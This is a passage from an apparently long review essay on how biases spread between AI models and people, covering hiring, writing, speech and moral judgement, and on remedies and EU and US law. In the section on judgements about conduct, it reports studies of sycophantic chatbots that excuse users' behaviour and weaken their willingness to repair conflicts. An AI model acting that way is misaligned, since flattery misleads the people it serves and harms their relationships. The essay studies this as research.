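| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the moderately biased AI almost exactly. They departed significantly from the AI's recommendations only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed them about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time for low-status jobs. Participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant were still influenced in some conditions.

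People may resist severe bias no more than moderate bias, even though severe bias is more obvious. Suppose they go against the AI in 10% of tasks, however biased it is, whether from disagreement or carelessness. With a severely biased AI, their choices would differ from its recommendations by 10 points. With an AI that favours white candidates 74% of the time, some of their departures would cancel out, and the difference would be only about 5 points, which is harder to detect.

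The participants were online volunteers earning a fixed fee, not recruiters who would have to work with the people they chose. They saw the recommendations while deciding, so the experiment shows that people rely on a biased AI, but not that they would remain biased without it. Glickman and Sharot's participants did remain biased when they answered before seeing the AI's response. Still, reliance is enough to spread a bias if many employers use the same upstream model, since their human reviewers would do little to make the decisions independent.

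### Changes in writing and speech

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied whether AI changes a culture's ways of writing, rather than its opinions. They recruited 60 people who had lived all their lives in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote three short essays and an email, on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. About half received suggestions from GPT-4o, which often proposed pizza, sushi and Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to favour any culture.

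The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, affecting how they wrote as well as what they wrote about. On average, 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the AI, compared with 42% in the Americans'. Both groups wrote faster with the suggestions, but each accepted suggestion saved the Indians less effort.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that the Indians corrected suggestions in more of their essays, 63.5% against 59.4%. That would fit Castro and colleagues' theory, in which people further from the AI's default have more reason to correct it. However, the test counts 100 resamplings of the same essays as separate observations, and judging by the variation between resamplings, the difference could easily be due to chance. The finding that the Indians relied more on the assistant, even though it suited them less, is more secure. The study measured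 only text written with the AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone's style changed afterwards.

Speech gives better evidence of lasting change, because people can't paste a chatbot's sentences into a spontaneous conversation. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, using software to select unscripted speech. They looked for words that early versions of ChatGPT used much more than people did, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase". They compared each word with other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

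Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than the comparison predicted, with a 95% interval of 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and eight became less common (two clearly). When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates from before ChatGPT existed, they found no such rise.

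Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the predicted level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and 35% in a general sample. By then newer models had begun to replace the one that favoured the word most, and many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. Less exposure could explain a return to the predicted level, but the fall below it suggests that some speakers had started to avoid the word. This is the kind of social disapproval that Leibo and colleagues describe, but here it worked against the AI's influence. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common than predicted, perhaps because fewer people associated them with AI.

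Yakura and colleagues also tested whether people can pick up words directly from a chatbot. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". Three minutes after the game, the participants described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers chose the chatbot's words at random, so the difference must come from the conversation.

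Together, the podcast data, which cover years, and the experiment, which covers minutes, are good evidence that a widely used model can change how people speak. But a preference for "meticulous" is a bias only in the sense that it favors one way of speaking. People may resist changes to their political and moral views more than changes to their choice of adjectives.

### Judgements about conduct

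The central claim about norms is that AI can change what people consider appropriate. The closest direct tests concern how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict or to repair it. The answers also increased people's trust in the AI.

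*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a related experiment with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" while remaining polite and empathic. Each conversation concerned one personal issue and ended after the user's eighth message. As the title indicates, warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

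These studies concern real moral judgements, but a norm also requires people to expect others to judge similarly. A sycophantic chatbot excuses both sides of a quarrel.

Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, discuss a driving experiment in which a shared norm changed. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people steer robotic vehicles remotely towards each other. Someone had to give way, and over repeated rounds people could learn to take turns. They found that automatic steering prevented this reciprocity from developing, and that it remained absent after the automatic steering was switched off. The assistance was simple and gave no advice about manners. It apparently changed the norm by removing the situations in which people would have learned it. An AI could have the same effect if it settled every awkward exchange before the people involved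 had to.

None of these experiments tested the full prediction of the theory of appropriateness. A direct test would randomly assign models with different standards to moderate online communities. Weeks after the moderation ended, researchers would ask members what they thought others found acceptable and observe what the members themselves approved or condemned.

### Conventions among groups of models

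AI agents increasingly deal with one another, and conventions can form among them without any people taking part. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with the naming game, previously used with people. In each round, the experiment's program randomly pairs agents from a group, and each picks a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. The agents remember only their own last few encounters and never see what the whole group is doing.

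Each group had 24 to 200 copies of one language model, either a version of Llama or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first the copies used many different names. Once a name had by chance produced a few more matches than the others, the copies that had those matches in memory used it again, which made further matches on that name more likely. Soon nearly the whole group used one name, although no copy led the others.

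Some groups also settled on certain names much more often than chance would explain, even when a single copy with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference between them. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose there are two names, A and B, and every copy starts by choosing each half the time. A quarter of the pairs match on A, a quarter match on B, and half fail to match. Copies that matched repeat their choice. Copies that failed remember one A and one B, and suppose that in this position they choose A 55% of the time. The share of A in the next round is then

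0.25 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.525.

From then on, A matches slightly more often than B, and the reward for matching widens the gap. Asking one copy for its first choice would reveal no bias, because the tendency appears only in how each copy reacts to a mixed history. A developer who thought to test a single model with made-up histories could therefore find it.

The researchers also added copies that always used a different name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The number varied greatly with the model and with how strongly the group favoured the old name. In some cases a few per cent of the group was enough, while others required about two-thirds. The 25% figure from Centola and colleagues' experiment with people therefore can't be used to predict what a group of models will do.

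The names in this game have no moral or political content, and the copies earned points only by agreeing. Models that screen applicants for rival employers don't interact or gain from agreeing, so the mechanism wouldn't apply to them. It is more relevant to teams of agents that must coordinate, for example on how to label customers or which requests to treat as suspicious.

### From people back to new models

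A bias could keep growing if people learned it from a model and passed it to the next model through their own writing. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, state that this already happens and that biases "compound across generations". They support the step from model to people mainly with Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. They also cite studies in which newer models were more biased than older ones, but these do not show that earlier models' influence on people caused the increase. Changes in model size or training methods could have caused it instead.

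In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu and colleagues propose that the feedback loop between people and models can entrench a society's existing beliefs, including false ones, and reduce the variety of opinion. The danger is that people and models count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose most users weakly believe something, and a model learns this from their conversations and repeats it. The users take its answer as new support and become more confident. The next model then learns from their greater confidence, although nobody has made any new observation. In their mathematical analysis, the group can become certain of a falsehood if people and the model trust each other enough. They found a similar loss of variety in simulations in which language models played the users.

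Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They describe this as consistent with their hypothesis.

Another possible explanation is that a new version attracts different users or tasks. People also often repeat a chatbot's wording in follow-up questions, and what they type may not reflect what they believe. A loop through people would build up slowly, so a sudden drop fits a direct effect of the new version better. The conversations span only about a year, and the researchers could not see whether these users' changed messages affected a later model. People did drop the habit of using "delve" after a model had spread it, which is evidence against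 lock-in in at least one case.

Even if people do pass a bias back, other data may dilute it. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the original bias was 3.1 points, and people who had worked with the classifier reached 11.4 points by the end. If they supplied a tenth of the next classifier's training answers and people like the original group supplied the rest, the average bias in the data would be

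0.1 × 11.4 + 0.9 × 3.1 = 3.9 points.

That is about a quarter more than before. The next classifier could exaggerate the bias again if the answers were noisy, but the bias would probably stay near 3.9 if they were mostly accurate. The calculation also assumes that the 11.4 points last until someone collects the answers, which the experiment did not test.

So far, only theory and simulation have shown people influenced by one model making a new model more biased. Experiments with real people have shown them taking on a model's opinions or judgements, but only over minutes or a single session. The podcast study followed people's speech for years, but it measured vocabulary rather than opinions or judgements. Glickman and Sharot came closest to running the whole loop. Their work had real people at the start and the end, but they did not train a second classifier on the answers of the people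 whom the first had influenced.

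## Remedies and the evidence for them

Developers can correct a bias in the upstream model, companies can correct it in their own products, and auditors can check whether many products fail the same people. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from simulations and laboratory tests, so their effect on products in use is largely unknown.

### Correcting the upstream model

A fix to an upstream model can reach every system that depends on it, as when Jigsaw narrowed the gap between Perspective's scores for "I am a woman" and "I am a man". But later training can remove much of the benefit, as Jin and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a corrected hate-speech detector on posts from a different source. Downstream developers can also remove an upstream fairness constraint, sometimes for good reasons.

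People also disagree about what counts as a fair or appropriate answer, and an upstream correction gives one developer's view the same reach as the bias it replaces. Developers try to include other views by showing people several answers to a question and training the model towards the ones those people choose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that this fails when the answers are too alike. For example, if a user writes about struggling with a loss, some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, nobody can choose a religious one, and the training data won't show that anyone wanted it.

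The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how much their preferences vary. Each person chose between four answers to everyday requests, three of which were designed to reflect different values. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values over traditional ones, and towards self-expression over economic and physical security. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range that the models covered.

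Zhang and colleagues tested asking one model for four answers at once and telling it that the answers should represent diverse values. This raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers then used answer sets to fine-tune models towards each kind of value in turn. Models trained on the varied sets won about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the originals, while those trained on ordinary sets did little better than chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models.

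The same AI judge chose the preferred answers for training and scored the results, so the comparison between datasets is fair but doesn't show that people liked the new answers better. Zhang and colleagues then collected choices from people for a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so few small companies could afford to repeat this work.

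A developer who has recorded how people's preferences differ still has to decide what to do about the disagreement. Averaging the preferences gives everyone the same compromise, while tailoring answers to each user risks telling people what they already think.

### Correcting products and mixing models

Correcting a bias in the finished product can work better, as it did for Jin and colleagues' detector. But each company has to find the bias and pay to correct it itself, and later changes can undo the correction. Some of the censorship that Perplexity had trained out of DeepSeek's R1 returned when the company compressed the model.

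Companies could also avoid sharing a model. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, far fewer applicants got no interviews when companies used different models than when they shared one. The number was still much higher than it would have been if the companies had decided independently. Using different models doesn't remove a bias that all the available models have, such as the preference for younger candidates that Bone and colleagues found in all ten models they tested. Combining the models into an ensemble pools their information but still gives every employer the same list.

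### Adding randomness to decisions

Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that decision-makers should often allocate scarce goods partly by lottery. They start from the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, in which people can have a claim to a good because they need, deserve or merit it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery respects both. If one claim is slightly stronger, Broome thinks it implausible that the other patient should have no chance, so he favours a lottery that gives stronger claims better odds.

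Their other reason is that scores may be wrong, yet an employer who interviews strictly by rank treats even a tiny difference in score as decisive. If many employers do this with similar scores, the same people miss out on interviews every time.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly, since a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win a kidney over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues accept this point and propose a partial lottery, in which people with the highest scores win outright, those with the lowest lose, and only those near the threshold draw lots.

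Suppose four employers use the same model to rank the same 1,000 applicants, and each interviews 250. If they all follow the ranking, they interview the same 250 people and the other 750 get no interviews. Now suppose each employer interviews the top 125 and uses its own lottery to fill the other 125 places from the next 250 people. Each person in the lotteries has a one-in-two chance of an interview with each employer, and so a one-in-sixteen chance of getting no interviews.

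To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that 80% of the top 125 applicants are suitable for the job, 62% of the next 125, and 58% of the 125 after that. The results are:

| | No lottery | Separate lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with no interview | 750 | about 641 |
| Share of interviewees who are suitable | 71% | 70% |
| Suitable people ranked 126 to 375 with no interview | about 73 | about 9 |

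Each employer interviews two or three fewer suitable people, but many more suitable people get at least one interview. This works only if the employers draw lots separately. If the vendor runs one lottery and sends every employer the same result, 750 people again get nothing. The lottery also doesn't help the 625 people ranked too low to enter it. If a fault in the upstream model puts everyone with a two-column CV at the bottom, they stay there. The lottery spreads interviews more widely but doesn't create jobs, so Hedden and Raghavan's argument about a fixed number of places still applies to the final hiring.

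In Jain and colleagues' simulations, each decision-maker had slightly different scores. With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by 2% reduced systemic rejection by more than 20%. Jain and colleagues also used records of about 78,000 unemployed people in Switzerland. The task was to direct help to the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Allocating half of the places by lottery near the threshold reduced accuracy by only 0.8%.

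The lottery reduced accuracy only slightly, partly because the predictions were weak. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of the people selected had stayed unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. A lottery would reduce accuracy more where a model can reliably distinguish people just above the threshold from those just below it.

Jain and colleagues also tried limiting the lottery to people whose results were uncertain. They trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone selected by all the versions, and drew lots among those selected by only some. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for an equally large lottery around the threshold. Another lottery targeted people unlike most of those in the training data, who are the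 most likely to be harmed by gaps in it. About a fifth of the population entered that lottery, but there were so few places that each person had only about a 1% to 4% chance of getting one.

The proposal to randomize decisions doesn't extend to every setting. A criminal court, for instance, should judge each defendant's case on its own merits, not against other defendants' cases. The argument for randomness seems equally weak for content filters, because allowing one harmless post doesn't take a place from another.

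A broader aim is to give people more than one route to an opportunity. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) build on Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, which examines how severely each decision point restricts opportunities and how legitimate the restriction is. They argue that easing severe bottlenecks is urgent. On this view, adding a lottery to a test that every employer requires would help less than having some employers not require it.

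### Training several models on one dataset

A vendor could instead train a separate model for each client and try to make their errors fall on different people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a single dataset can produce k models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person.

Let q be the probability that one newly trained model is wrong about a particular person. If k models learn from k independent datasets, the probability that all of them are wrong about that person is q to the power k. If they learn from the same dataset, they may all repeat errors that come from the data. Errors can also come from random choices during training, such as the model's starting weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices, so training again with a new seed may avoid such errors.

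The method uses a training procedure with a property called pointwise replicability, which means that if the dataset changes but the seed does not, the model's prediction about any given person must stay the same with probability at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is small. Because changing the data rarely changes the prediction, most errors must depend on the seed, and each new seed gives the person a new chance at a correct prediction. The vendor therefore trains k models on the same data with k different seeds.

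Cohen and colleagues prove that if q is below one-half, the probability that all k models fail the person is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets. The first term covers seeds that usually give the wrong answer. Such a seed fails on more than half of datasets, so at most a share 2q of seeds can be like this. The second term covers seeds that depart from their usual answer on the dataset the vendor happens to have.

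For example, if q is 0.1, ρ is 0.01 and there are five models, the limit is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If five clients shared one model, they would all fail the person 10% of the time. But the limit holds for only 90% of datasets, and on the other 10% all five models might still fail together. Reducing ρ would help, but the data required grow roughly with 1/ρ², which is already 10,000 here. Cohen and colleagues accept that a vendor who doesn't need replicability for other reasons would usually do better to collect more data and train each model on a separate share.

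Splitting the data can help even when the vendor can't collect more. Cohen and colleagues draw on a result by Aden-Ali and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, two models each trained on half of a dataset can fail together less often than a single model trained on all of it fails. The result assumes that one of the rules the models can learn is always right, which is seldom true of decisions about people.

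Some shared errors are unavoidable without more data. Suppose a group of well-qualified people makes up 0.1% of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on that sample may then reject the group's members. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a sample of about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that the amount of data needed can grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable risk that all the models fail.

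A shared upstream model causes the same problem. Suppose half of the available upstream models would produce a 20% error rate for a particular person and the other half would produce no errors. If five products each used a separately and randomly chosen model, all five would fail that person about once in 100,000 times. If they shared one randomly chosen model, all five would fail about 16 times in 100,000. These results are purely mathematical, and Cohen and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

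### Audits across systems

An audit of one hiring product can't show whether the applicants it rejected were also rejected everywhere else. Bommasani and colleagues could follow applicants between employers only because the vendor, pymetrics, gave each person a single ID. They recommend that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain similar records from other vendors. The reports that large American employers file each year don't help, because they contain only totals for each workforce. Where privacy rules prevent agencies from linking records, Bommasani and colleagues suggest checking national employment surveys for longer job searches. This would be a crude guide, because job searches also lengthen in a recession.

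Auditors could also run the same set of applications through several vendors' products, much as pymetrics did for the researchers with its own models. They would not need to track where anyone had applied, but they would need the vendors to cooperate. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their critical findings will discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.

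Another recommended remedy is to test for adverse impact at each position, because pooling data from all of a vendor's clients can hide large gaps. But many positions have too few applicants for a reliable test, so auditors may need the pooled figures as well.

Disclosing the model behind each product would show buyers when two apparently independent tools share an upstream model. It would also let agencies measure how common monoculture is, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. But disclosure can't replace tests of outcomes, because models from different companies also share many errors.

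### European law

The EU's AI Act regulates upstream models directly. Article 53, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' training, testing and evaluation results. Developers must give this documentation to the authorities on request and provide information to companies that build the models into their own systems. This information could help those companies learn what they depend on, but the article gives job applicants and social media users no right to it.

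Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, a category that includes those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models and assess and reduce systemic risks. The definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers significant effects on fundamental rights or society that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". That closely describes a bias passing from an upstream model into many products. Both articles have applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build on a model can now complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken these rules.

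Tsirtsis and colleagues nonetheless argue that the Act probably doesn't cover an AI that shifts the opinions in people's posts. They find it unclear whether Article 53 requires developers to test for such a bias, and they doubt that the bias is serious enough to be a systemic risk under Article 55. The Act classifies systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence votes, but a tool for polishing posts has no such purpose. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to address harm to civic discourse, but Tsirtsis and colleagues think researchers would first have to show that biased editing causes such harm.

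Their reading of Article 55 is open to dispute. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, includes "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" among the risks to consider (artificialintelligenceact.eu). But a developer could reply that making posts slightly more favourable to a cause discriminates against nobody. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

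Labels would not solve the problem either. Since 2 December 2026, the duty to mark AI-generated text has also applied to systems that were on the market before August, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The AI Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. Even where the duty applies, a mark shows that an AI produced the text but not whether the AI changed the writer's opinion.

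The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. For systems used in employment, education and credit, an amendment has delayed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment also gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could make audits easier, since testing for racial bias requires knowing people's race.

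These duties apply to each system separately, so ten hiring tools could all comply and still reject the same person. Human oversight may not help much, because the people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment mostly followed a biased AI's recommendations.

### American law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, partly because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor data from many employers, and its worked example appears to pool all of that data. An audit of pooled data could miss the kind of disparity that Bommasani and colleagues found at individual pymetrics positions.

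Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact. But Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the EEOC may withdraw its hiring guidelines. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers themselves, though that would be hard without access to the employer's or vendor's records. Discrimination law also offers little to an applicant whom every employer rejects for a reason unrelated to race, sex, age or another protected trait.

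A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet the rule's transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results. The neutrality rule covers deliberate slants, so it would not obviously apply to an editing tool that shifts opinions by accident. The order is also limited to what the government buys, but if a developer retrained its main model to win federal contracts, its other customers would get the changed model too, and the government's idea of neutrality could spread in the same way as a developer's idea of fairness.
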